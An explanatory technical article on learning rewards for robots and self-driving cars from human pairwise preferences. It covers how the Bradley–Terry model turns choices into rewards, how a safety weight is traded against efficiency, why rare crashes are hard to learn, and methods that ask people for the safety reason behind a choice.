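# Weighing safety against efficiency in rewards learned from human preferences

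## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and where safety enters

Preference-based reward learning gives a robot or a self-driving car its goal without anyone writing that goal down as a formula. People watch pairs of short clips of the machine's behaviour and choose the better clip in each pair. A program fits a numerical score, the reward, to those choices, and engineers then train the machine to score as highly as it can. A problem arises when the safer clip is also the slower one, because the person's single choice then depends on both how much they care about speed and how much they care about safety.

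Engineers turned to the method because rewards are hard to write by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A simple reward formula based on its sensor readings will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. People can demonstrate the task instead, but this is much harder than choosing between two clips. Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that demonstrations are often poor, since a machine with many joints is awkward to steer by remote control.

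### The procedure

These terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of a car and of the vehicles around it. An *action* is a control input, such as a steering angle. A *policy* is the rule that selects an action in each state. A *reward* is a number assigned to each step, and the policy should maximise the total. In Bıyık's introductory example, a robot reaching for an object on a desk may gain reward as it gets closer and lose reward when it hits an obstacle. Its reward therefore combines task efficiency (how fast, short or productive the behaviour is) and safety in one number. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, and a *trajectory segment*, or clip, is a short stretch of it.

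The modern form of the procedure comes from Christiano and colleagues, who ran it as a loop. The current policy acts, and a program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from the resulting trajectories. A person compares each pair and answers left, right, tie or "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" answers and stores the rest as labels of 1 if the person preferred the first clip, 0 if they preferred the second, and 0.5 for a tie. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these labels. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to collect more of the predicted reward, and the next clips are drawn from the new behaviour.

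People needed three to five seconds per answer. For simulated robots, the team collected about 700 labels per task from people, and these worked almost as well as simulated labels, which a program computes from a known reward. It also mattered that labels were collected throughout training. When the team gathered them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the trained player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

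To get from choices to rewards, the procedure relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for estimating scores from paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one clip rises with the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Write $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's output at step $t$, and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of those outputs over a clip $\sigma$. Then the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

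$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

Chess players will recognise the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap in points between two players gives the odds of a win. Fitting the reward model means minimising the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs, with $\mu$ as the preference label:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A,\,B,\,\mu)} \Big[\mu \log P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu)\log P(B \succ A)\Big]$$

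The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the choice the person made, and it grows without bound as that probability approaches zero. Christiano and colleagues softened this penalty by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at a steady rate however obvious the choice is. Nine years later, the core of the method has barely changed. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) both start from the same probability and loss. The formula assumes that people judge the sum of rewards inside the clip, though Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge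 how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best possible ones.

The last step, from reward to behaviour, now takes several forms. One is trial and error, which is easy to run in a simulator. But according to *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a 2026 paper on robot arms, PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, needs too many trials for a real robot. Kazantzidis and colleagues use planning instead of a trained policy. Their program simulates many possible action sequences, scores each with the reward model, carries out the first few actions of the best one and then plans again. Other researchers skip the reward model and fit a policy directly to the comparisons, still under the Bradley–Terry assumption. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) tests its method with and without a reward model.

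### Two clips of a car

Take two clips of equal duration. In clip A the car covers 60 metres and leaves the road once. In clip B it covers 40 metres and stays on the road throughout. Let the reward be 0.1 per metre, minus a fixed amount for each road departure. That fixed amount is the *safety weight*: how much efficiency the reward gives up to avoid one unit of unsafe behaviour. With a weight of 3, clip A scores 6 − 3 = 3 and clip B scores 4. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers B. (The allowance for random answers would bring it down to 0.71.) Other weights give other predictions:

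| Safety weight | Score of A | Score of B | Probability that a person prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |

Learning uses the table in reverse, inferring the weight from people's choices. If 73 people in 100 choose B, and the reward per metre stays at 0.1, a weight of 3 fits best. If all 100 choose B, no finite weight fits best, because increasing the weight always lowers the loss further. In practice, engineers add a penalty on extreme parameter values, which keeps the weight finite. The weight learned from a unanimous vote for the safer clip therefore depends partly on the penalty settings they choose.

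The car's behaviour depends on the ratio of the two numbers, which represents what people want. Dividing 3 by 0.1 gives 30, so a policy that maximises this reward will leave the road whenever doing so gains more than 30 metres. Doubling both numbers does not change the best way to drive, but it raises the predicted share of people who choose B to 0.88, because larger numbers represent more consistent choices.

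This reward is a weighted sum of two features, metres and departures. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses the same form, which lets anyone read the safety weight directly. In a neural network, the trade-off between metres and departures is spread over thousands of parameters, so engineers can find it only by scoring clips and looking at the results.

### Why safety is hard to read from labels

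Unsafe events are so rare that the labels on nearly all pairs of clips from ordinary driving hold no information about the safety weight. When neither clip contains a road departure, the weight multiplies zero on both sides and drops out of the formula. The United States had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to the federal road-safety agency NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). Injury crashes are more common, but still too rare for a random sample of clips to catch many. Data through March 2026 from the robotaxi company Waymo put the human benchmark on the streets where it operates at 3.91 injury crashes per million miles, or one in about 256,000 miles. At 30 miles an hour, a two-second clip covers a sixtieth of a mile, so a random sample would need about 15 million clips, on average, to include one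 such crash. At Waymo's own rate of 0.71 per million miles, it would need about 85 million.

Road departures and near misses are more common than injuries, but a random set of a few hundred or a few thousand labels will still contain hardly any. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) calls this scarcity, combined with the enormous variety of driving situations, the root cause of the safety problem in self-driving. Researchers make up for the scarcity by producing unsafe clips on purpose. Kazantzidis and colleagues tell a person to drive into unsafe states inside a learned simulator, where nobody can get hurt. Active learning also helps, because the program next shows the pair whose answer should reveal most about the weights.

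Even a well-chosen comparison conveys "at most a single bit", as Hwang and colleagues put it, whereas a demonstration supplies an action for every state along the way. If a perfectly consistent person chooses clip B, we learn only that their safety weight is above 2. Someone who would leave the road to gain 25 metres gives the same answer as someone who would not leave it for any distance. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to show further pairs in which leaving the road gains more distance.

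The label also doesn't contain the reason for the choice. The person may have picked B because the car stayed on the road, because it drove gently, or because of something in the background. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a large box. If every pair shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward model can fit the labels perfectly by colour alone, and then fail when the large box is blue. Similarly, if every fast driving clip includes a departure from the road and no slow clip does, a penalty on speed fits the labels exactly as well as a penalty on departures. A car trained on that speed penalty would crawl along an empty straight road, and it would get no extra penalty for drifting slowly onto the verge.

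More labels do not necessarily fix this. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), rewards fitted to 52,326 comparisons predicted unseen labels about as well as training labels. Policies trained on those rewards still behaved badly, and the learned rewards scored this behaviour above that of policies trained on the true reward. Accuracy on held-out labels is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned the safety constraint, the condition that behaviour should meet no matter how much efficiency is lost.

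People also differ in what they count as unsafe. In a driving study in Bıyık's thesis, one participant preferred colliding with another car to leaving the road. A second participant regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to go faster. A program that pools labels from such people fits a single reward to differing opinions.

### A weight, a limit or a priority order

Engineers can build a safety requirement into a machine in at least three ways. A *weight* sets how many extra metres offset one departure, so enough extra distance can always make up for a departure. A *limit* caps the expected number of departures and lets the car go as fast as it can within that cap; the standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process. A *priority order*, also called a lexicographic order, ranks the clip with fewer departures first, whatever the distance, and compares metres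 only when departures are equal.

These are easy to mix up, and the founding experiment mixed two of them. For Ant, a simulated walking robot, Christiano and colleagues gave their labellers a priority order in which standing upright came first and speed was only a tie-breaker. The labels were then used to fit a reward model that adds up points step by step, so staying upright could only be worth some finite amount of speed. This did no harm for Ant. The human labels produced a better walker than the simulated labels did, apparently because of the instruction about standing upright. But the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee that the learned reward will preserve the priority order.

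Researchers have settled on four positions about where safety belongs:

- Price safety in one reward, and let people's choices set the weight.
- Ask people for the safety reason. Kazantzidis and colleagues have viewers mark whether each clip is safe, and they give a choice made for safety a stronger label than one made for progress.
- Learn a separate safety cost with a limit. The score for unsafe behaviour, the cost function, stays apart from the reward. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) gathers safety feedback separately from preferences in this way, with real people judging simulated driving at an intersection and in a U-turn.
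- Fix the rules and learn only the rest. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) writes the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never leave the road", and uses preferences to settle what the rules leave open.

The papers differ on four questions. The first is whether people put safety first or trade it against time. A single weight can describe a trade, but if people put safety first, any finite weight will at some distance recommend a departure that they would reject. The second is whether their labels judge what happened in the clip or what could have gone wrong. A car that stops a few inches from a wall has not crashed, so it would lose points only if the labels judge what could have gone wrong. The third is whether a program can recover safety from labels that mix different motives and different people. If it can,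 collecting reasons and separate safety labels is extra work for little gain. The fourth is whether the learned balance holds in large driving models and on real roads, where a car will meet situations that no labelled clip contained.

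## The case for one reward that prices safety against progress

Supporters of a single reward start from the fact that nobody can drive without accepting some risk. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car surrounded by others on a busy road, whose driver can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. People drive anyway because they want to get somewhere. Supporters conclude that people already trade risk against progress at some rate, that comparisons between clips can reveal this rate, and that the car should use it.

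### Why a strict priority on risk would forbid driving

Suppose a car had to minimise the probability of harm first, and could consider travel time only to break ties. Parking is nearly always less risky than driving, so the two would rarely tie and the car would stay parked.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone who gives one aim strict priority over another can treat risk in three ways, all of them bad. They can forbid every action that has some chance of doing the harm, which rules out almost everything. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, calls this the Paralysis Problem and gives driving as an everyday example. They can forbid only actions that are certain to do harm, but then the rule almost never applies. Or they can pick a threshold. Suppose a trip is acceptable if its chance of a serious crash is below one in a million. A trip to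 work at 0.8 in a million passes, and so does an equally risky trip home. Their combined risk is about 1.6 in a million, so the rule permits each trip but forbids the two taken together.

Deriving an exchange rate between safety and progress requires a further assumption, the continuity axiom, which is part of the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Suppose someone would rather arrive than stay at home, and would rather stay at home than crash. According to the axiom, there is some probability of arriving safely at which this person is indifferent between setting out and staying at home. That probability fixes their exchange rate between crashes and trips. A person with a strict priority order violates the axiom, because for them no probability short of certainty is high enough. But they can still rank every pair of options without their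 preferences forming a cycle, so they aren't inconsistent in the everyday sense. The claim that any consistent chooser has an exchange rate is therefore true only if consistency includes continuity.

Some philosophers think that strict priorities can survive. Lee-Stronach accepts that a fixed threshold, applied to each act on its own, gives conflicting verdicts, but argues that other absolute rules avoid this by using unorthodox methods of deciding under risk. *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) defends priority orders in a similar way. He considers fixing the level at which the rule applies as one way to avoid the conflict. For cars, that could mean a threshold for a whole fleet over a year instead of one for each trip. So the conflicting verdicts rule out the simplest priority order over probabilities, but not more elaborate ones.

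It also gives no reason to object to a labeller who compares two finished clips and always picks the one with fewer road departures. The labeller already knows how both clips ended, so can apply this rule without ruling out driving altogether.

### Learning the price from weighted features

The usual way to express a price is a linear reward, a weighted sum like the earlier one for metres and road departures. If $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a trajectory $\xi$, and $w$ lists their weights, the reward is

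$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) uses four driving features: distance to the nearest lane centre, speed, heading and distance to other vehicles. A person's choice between clips A and B then depends only on $w \cdot (\phi(A) - \phi(B))$, where $\phi$ gives a clip's features and $w$ their weights. If people made no mistakes, each answer would divide the space of possible weights with a flat boundary, and the program could discard the weights on the wrong side.

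Most pairs of clips cut off only a sliver, so the program has to select its questions. It keeps a sample of weight settings that fit the answers so far (1,000 of them in this study) and looks for the pair of clips that solves

$$\max_{A,B}\ \min\Big\{\mathbb{E}_w\big[1-P(A\succ B\mid w)\big],\ \mathbb{E}_w\big[1-P(B\succ A\mid w)\big]\Big\}$$

The first term measures how much of the sample an answer of "A" would rule out, and the second does the same for "B". The program maximises the smaller of the two, which favours pairs on which the remaining settings split about evenly. Solving this separately for each question took 79 seconds in the driving simulator, too long to keep a person waiting. Bıyık and Sadigh cut the time to about 5.5 seconds per question by choosing ten questions at once from 500,000 pairs prepared in advance. Their best method shortlists the 200 most informative pairs, then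 repeatedly drops the less informative of the two most similar pairs until ten remain.

Ten people each answered 150 of these questions. About 70 answers were enough for the simulated car to drive sensibly. Most participants had very similar weights. The exceptions were the two people described earlier with unusual views on collisions, and the program was less certain about their weights. In the test of the finished driving, Bıyık and Sadigh fixed the car's speed and let the program optimise only the steering, so the car couldn't slow down to be safer. The study therefore shows that a few dozen comparisons can produce reasonable steering, but it gives little evidence of how many are needed to learn a trade-off between safety and speed.

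Five years later, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, had the program ask its questions during the drive. Before deployment, they train a policy on many reward functions that differ in preferred lane, speed, acceleration and following distance. On the road, the program keeps a probability for each of these rewards and updates it after every answer. At each step it estimates how much learning the person's choice between two actions would improve its next decisions, and it asks only when that improvement exceeds a set threshold. For example, a car stuck behind a slower one might ask whether to brake or to overtake on the right, because a cautious and an aggressive driver would answer differently.

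In a study with 22 people, this method asked 8.2 questions on average, and the car's speed was within 7.9% of what people had said they wanted. A method that asked whenever it was uncertain needed 10.3 questions and missed by 14.7%. Myers and colleagues measured how well the car matched people's preferred speed and lane, but not collisions or near misses. They also assume people can answer instantly, which they concede is a problem in city traffic.

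### What a choice shows about the safety weight

In the two-clip example, where leaving the road gains the car 20 metres, an error-free choice of clip B puts the safety weight $w$ above 2. The same reasoning works for any distance. If leaving the road once gains the car $d$ metres, still at 0.1 per metre, then

$$\text{choosing the safer clip} \Rightarrow w > 0.1\,d, \qquad \text{choosing the other clip} \Rightarrow w < 0.1\,d$$

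A short series of questions could go like this:

| Metres gained by leaving the road | Clip chosen | Range left for the safety weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Stays on the road | Above 2 |
| 160 | Leaves the road | 2 to 16 |
| 80 | Leaves the road | 2 to 8 |
| 50 | Stays on the road | 5 to 8 |

The least progress this person would accept in exchange for a departure is between 50 and 80 metres. If we knew in advance that it was below 1,000 metres, we could find it to the nearest metre by asking ten questions that each halved the range.

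The upper limits in the table came from the two answers in which the person chose the clip with the road departure. Without at least one such answer, the range has no upper limit. Someone who always picks the safer clip may even put safety strictly first, so that no amount of progress would make up for a road departure.

A learning program will still produce a number. Bıyık and Sadigh cap the overall size of the weights and average those that remain plausible. Suppose we apply this to a single error-free choice of clip B, with metres and departures as the only features, no negative weights, and every mix of the two equally likely at the start. The average is about 40 metres per departure, twice the distance in the question. If the question had offered 50 metres, the same answer would have given about 100. The number comes from the question and the starting assumptions, and would be the same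 for a person who chose clip B but had no rate at which they would trade metres for departures.

An experimenter can measure how much progress offsets a road departure by increasing the distance the car travels in the clip with the departure until the person prefers that clip, if they ever do. This won't work for serious crashes, because hardly anyone would choose the clip with the crash, however far the car got. But people accept a small chance of a crash whenever they drive, so the penalty for crashes has to come from comparisons between different chances of a crash.

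### How much crashing a reward permits

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this idea into a test that anyone can run on a reward function. They compare a trip that succeeds, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space. Write $G$ for the total reward of each. The indifference point is the probability $p$ of success at which driving and staying parked score equally:

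$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

At that point there are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash, and the crashed trip adds half a trip's distance. The distance driven per crash is therefore

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

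One of their cases is a 2018 reward for crossing an intersection. The car gets 1 for reaching its goal, loses 10 for a collision, and loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing totals 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until time runs out −1. Driving and waiting therefore have the same expected reward when the chance of a successful crossing, $p$, is about 0.835, or five successful crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving scores higher on average than waiting as long as the car crashes less than once every 110 metres.

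Of the nine published reward functions that Knox and colleagues could evaluate, seven scored crashing halfway through a trip above staying parked. In one of the seven, for a roundabout task, a collision subtracted 10 points, which the car regained in about one metre of driving. Even the strictest of the nine would score driving above staying parked at one crash per 1.02 kilometres. By a rough estimate, drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash about 2,000 times less often.

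The distances depend on assumptions about trip length and speed, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where crashing is harmless. Neither point justifies the other eight, because the gap is a factor of thousands. A better defence is that a program punished heavily for crashes may learn to avoid them by never moving, and so never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The true value should still be part of the goal from the start.

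Engineers wrote these rewards by hand, and all eight teams that described their process had adjusted the numbers by trial and error. Learned weights can fail the same test, though supporters of preference learning can cite this trial and error as a reason to ask people instead. Our example reward, with 0.1 per metre and a safety weight of 3, predicted sensible choices between two short clips. If a parked car scores zero, it also scores driving above parking unless the car leaves the road more than once every 30 metres. People who preferred clip B weren't endorsing that, because they were comparing two cars already moving and were never asked whether the trip should take place.

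### Weights that change while the car drives

A trade-off learned once is a poor fit for a passenger who is in a hurry one day and carsick the next. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a single driving policy that takes the weights on different goals as an input, so a user can change them during a trip without retraining. The user divides a fixed amount of weight among aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. During training, the program draws a new random mix of weights for every run, and the policy learns to drive under all of them. In the CARLA driving simulator, more weight on speed made the car faster, and more weight on comfort made it slower and smoother.

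The passenger can change the style weights but not the penalties for collisions, leaving the road or crossing into another lane, which belong to a fixed core reward. Behaviour depends on the ratio between the style rewards and these penalties, so changing the style weights also changes how much the penalties matter. With all of the weight on speed, the car earns up to 1.75 points per step for holding its target speed, at ten steps a second. Hitting another car subtracts 5 points plus an amount for the force of the impact, and ending the run subtracts another 5. Leaving the impact aside, that equals about 0.6 seconds of speed reward at the maximum rate. The main deterrent is probably that a collision ends the run, so the car loses everything it could still have earned.

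Surmann and colleagues report collision rates only as averages over all mixes of weights, so we can't tell whether the car crashes more often in its aggressive setting. On average, the policy completed 57% of the route distance. The researchers also sampled the weights by computer, so the study shows that a policy can follow a stated trade-off but doesn't show whether people can state the one they want.

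### Rare crashes, missing features and unfamiliar roads

A learned weight is needed most for crashes, but short clips help least in learning it. Suppose the car should set out only if it causes injury crashes less often than the human benchmark given earlier, one in about 256,000 miles. If the car earns 0.1 points per metre and zero when parked, an injury crash needs a weight of about 41 million points. Two short clips differ by only tens of metres of progress, so comparing them can only show that the weight is more than a handful of points.

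The best reply is to take the price of a crash from another source. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every feature in money, so that the features add up without separate weights. Governments already do this for road deaths, using a "value of statistical life" that prices small reductions in the risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation's figure was \$11.6 million in 2020. At that value and the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the risk of a death costs about 13 cents a mile. A trip is then worth taking if its benefit exceeds this and its other costs, and nobody has to choose between clips of fatal crashes. This keeps safety and progress in one reward, but the price of a crash, the most important number in it, no longer comes from people's comparisons of driving.

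Even if the reward weights safety correctly, it is hard to confirm that the car crashes at the right rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. A car with exactly that rate would have a better than one in three chance of completing a million test hours, or 30 million miles at 30 miles an hour, without a fatal accident. Testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software. This difficulty affects every method of building in safety, though, so it doesn't count against a weighted reward in particular.

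A linear reward also doesn't account for anything its designers left out. If passenger comfort isn't among the features, the reward doesn't penalize harsh braking. A robot navigation experiment suggests how much this can matter. In *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences*, Keselman, Shih and colleagues (2023) tuned a simulated robot to move through four crowded scenes, each with its own goal, such as waiting to cross and then passing behind people. One method fitted a linear reward to pairwise choices, using a benchmark's standard measures, such as path length and distance from pedestrians. The 113 viewers in the analysis gave its robots the lowest ratings, or tied for the lowest, in all four scenes. When the team fitted a linear reward to choices collected by a different method, the resulting robot failed to reach its destination in the scene the paper illustrates, and the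 results were similar in the other scenes.

Keselman and colleagues got better results when they dropped the reward. Their program tries a batch of settings, sorts them by the person's choices, and draws the next batch from near the best ones. The preferences were evidently good enough to tune a robot, which suggests that the linear reward was the weak part. The experiment doesn't show whether that reward lacked the right features or needed nonlinear relationships between them. Supporters of a single reward can respond by adding features or using a neural network that finds its own. With a network, they can no longer read off how much the reward weighs a crash against progress, although they can still run the parked-car test on it.

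A weight that suits one road can also be wrong for another. If a reward penalises driving close to other cars, a weight learned from clips of car parks would be far too low for a motorway, where a gap of two metres is terrifying. Knox and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed rewarded ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of outcomes. One reward penalised every lane change, even one made to get away from an erratic pedestrian. They advise rewarding outcomes, such as arriving or not hitting anyone, because their value depends much less on the road. They add that values and driving cultures differ between regions, so a car may need several reward functions, or one that takes the region as an input.

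That advice is hard to follow in preference learning. Many clips show near misses, gaps and lane positions, so people's choices can set weights for them, but those weights are tied to the roads in the clips. A weight on injuries would carry over much better to other roads, but almost no clip contains an injury. Active questioning helps only in part, because a program can simulate any number of crashes, but if people always reject them, their answers set no upper limit on the weight a crash should have. A fixed weight also doesn't limit how often the car does something unsafe, so some researchers score unsafe behavior separately from the reward and set a limit on that score.

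## The case for asking people whether safety was the reason

A smaller change is to keep the single reward but ask, with each comparison, whether safety was the reason for the choice. Someone who has just watched two clips usually knows why one was better, and recording only the choice discards that knowledge. A program could infer the reason from further comparisons, but it might need many, whereas asking takes about a second.

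### Naming the feature that decided the choice

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked people to compare pairs of simulated drives and, after each comparison, to say which feature of the reward was most responsible for their preference. The reward was linear in seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and distance to the edge of the road.

A feature's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two clips. Basu and colleagues assume that people usually name the largest contribution, so the probability that they name feature $f$ is

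$$P(f \mid w, A, B) = \frac{e^{\beta w_f |\phi_f(A)-\phi_f(B)|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta w_i |\phi_i(A)-\phi_i(B)|}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably people identify it. The program combines this with the usual probability of the choice itself and updates its estimate of the weights after every answer.

In the two-clip example, the extra question would be redundant, because choosing clip B already shows that avoiding a road departure is worth more than the 2 points for the extra 20 metres. But suppose the car also brakes more gently in clip B. The choice then shows only that gentle braking and staying on the road are together worth more than 2 points, and the braking could account for all of that value. If the person makes no errors and names the departure as the main reason, avoiding it must be worth more than 2 points by itself. The answers still set no upper limit on the safety weight.

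Ten people each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the extra question. The program fitted a reward to each set, and the participants then compared the resulting drives in ten test situations. They chose the drive from the reward learned with reasons 74% of the time and rated it higher for combining safety and efficiency. These results are opinions about short simulated drives, not collision counts. In a small pilot, people also chose more consistently when asked for reasons, possibly because the program then selected pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare.

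The method depends on features that people can understand. A driver can say whether distance to the road edge mattered, but not whether the 143rd output of a neural network did.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also use what people leave out. If someone explains a choice without mentioning a feature, their method treats that feature as irrelevant. It swaps the feature's values between the two options and stores the result as a new comparison with the same winner. Thirty-six people tried versions of the task in a mushroom-picking game. Describing the relevant features did not take significantly longer than only making choices, but comparing the mushrooms on every feature did.

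The swap is risky when the reward must weigh safety against efficiency. Suppose the car that stays on the road also travels further, 60 metres against 40, and the viewer says they chose it because the other car left the road. Swapping the distances creates a pair in which the car that stays on the road travels 20 metres less than the other. The program would record that the viewer still prefers it, although the viewer was never asked about that trade-off.

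People can give their reasons in free text, without referring to a list of features. Hwang and colleagues collect reasons this way, mainly to make the reward model rely less on accidental cues such as colour.

### Asking about safety first

Kazantzidis and colleagues ask a simpler question, whether a clip is safe. The J in the name of their method, DROPJ, stands for "justifications", their word for reasons. They tested it in a car racing game with a winding track viewed from above, where driving on the grass or the kerb counts as unsafe.

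The first step is to build a simulator from 600 recorded drives. One neural network compresses each picture of the track into 32 numbers, and another predicts how those numbers will change after a steering, accelerator or brake command. The predicted numbers are turned back into pictures so that a person can drive in the simulator with the arrow keys. The recordings need no scores, but they must include some unsafe driving for the simulator to learn from. For a real vehicle, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest recording gentle contact with foam barriers. If a hazard is too dangerous to stage, such as driving off a cliff, they would count driving near the edge as unsafe.

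Next, a person does ten drives of about 30 seconds each in the simulator, deliberately leaving the road in places. This replaces a slow step in an earlier method, ReQueST, which computes informative clips by optimisation. ReQueST needed more than three minutes of computing per clip, or about four hours for one of its best reward models. Five minutes of human driving produced more varied clips and, with the same kind of feedback, a somewhat better driving agent.

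The program then draws random pairs of 20-step clips from these drives. The viewer says whether each clip is safe, and chooses between them only if both are. The answers determine the preference label:

| First clip safe? | Second clip safe? | Viewer's choice | Preference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not asked | 1 |
| No | Yes | Not asked | 0 |
| No | No | Not asked | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | First | 0.75 |
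| Yes | Yes | Second | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | Neither | 0.5 |

The engineer can change the values 1 and 0.75, called here the *label strengths* for safety and efficiency respectively. "Efficiency" stands for any reason other than safety. Each strength must be above 0.5 and at most 1. When the second clip wins, the label is 1 minus the strength.

With several hazards, the most severe reason that applies to the pair sets the strength. A harder version of the game adds potholes and other cars. Its designers rank hitting a car as at least as severe as hitting a pothole, a pothole as at least as severe as grass, and grass as at least as severe as any reason unrelated to safety. Write $J_k = 1$ if reason $k$ applies, with the reasons in order of severity, and $s_k$ for its label strength. If $P$ is the viewer's choice, the label is

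$$\mu = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{k-1}\mathbb{1}(J_i=0)\Big]\,\mathbb{1}(J_k=1)\,\Big[s_k\,\mathbb{1}(P=\text{first})+0.5\,\mathbb{1}(P=\text{tie})+(1-s_k)\,\mathbb{1}(P=\text{second})\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The product is therefore zero whenever a more severe reason applies, so only one term in the sum remains. If the car in the first clip hits another car while on the grass, and the car in the second clip drives safely, the label is $1 - s_{\text{car}}$ and the grass has no effect. To save time, viewers name only the most severe reason and pick the better clip.

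A reward model learns from these labels with the usual loss. The planner described earlier then drives the car. It compares 15 action sequences of 15 steps each and carries out the first four actions of the best one.

### What each label does to the reward

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.75 means that 75 in 100 people would choose the first clip of a pair. In DROPJ, the label comes from one person, who may have had no doubt, and it makes that person's choice count for less.

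To see by how much, let $g$ be the first clip's total reward minus the second's, and $\sigma(g)$ the predicted probability that the first clip wins. The slope of the usual loss for one pair is $\sigma(g)-\mu$, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the label:

$$g^* = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

The best gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, for a label of 0.75 and about 3.9 for a label of 0.98. A label of 1 has no best gap, just as a unanimous vote had no best-fitting safety weight. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) make the same point about training language models in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They add that incomplete fitting and a penalty on extreme values both keep the gap finite in practice.

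So when both clips are safe, the best-fitting advantage for the faster one is 1.1 points, whether it covers 5 metres more or 50, while the advantage for staying on the road has no upper limit.

The label strengths also fix an exchange rate between metres and road departures. Suppose the program learns a linear reward from only two pairs. In one, both cars stay on the road and the preferred car travels 20 metres further. The efficiency strength of 0.75 makes those 20 metres worth 1.1 points. The other pair is the earlier one, in which clip A gains 20 metres and leaves the road. To win by the required gap, clip B must first make up the 1.1 points for distance. The penalty for a departure is therefore 1.1 plus the gap, and dividing it by the reward per metre gives the rate:

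| Label strength for safety | Best reward gap | Extra metres that offset one departure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 60 |
| 0.98 | 3.9 | 91 |
| 1 | No finite value | No finite value |

The viewer's answers are the same in every row. They show that the viewer preferred staying on the road and that safety was the reason. The rate at which the reward trades safety against time comes from the engineer's setting and from the pairs that happened to come up. Kazantzidis and colleagues fairly describe the settings as adjustable priorities, but the resulting reward doesn't measure how people make that trade.

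The ceiling on efficiency also applies only to stretches about as long as a labelled clip. Suppose a road departure loses 5 points and good driving gains 1.1 points over a 20-step clip. A planner that looks 15 steps ahead will rarely choose a departure. But a policy trained on whole drives of 1,000 steps adds up efficiency for much longer, so if one departure brought it the advantage of five such clips, it would gain 5.5 points and lose 5. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested only the short-sighted planner, so their results don't show whether a policy trained on whole drives would still prioritize safety.

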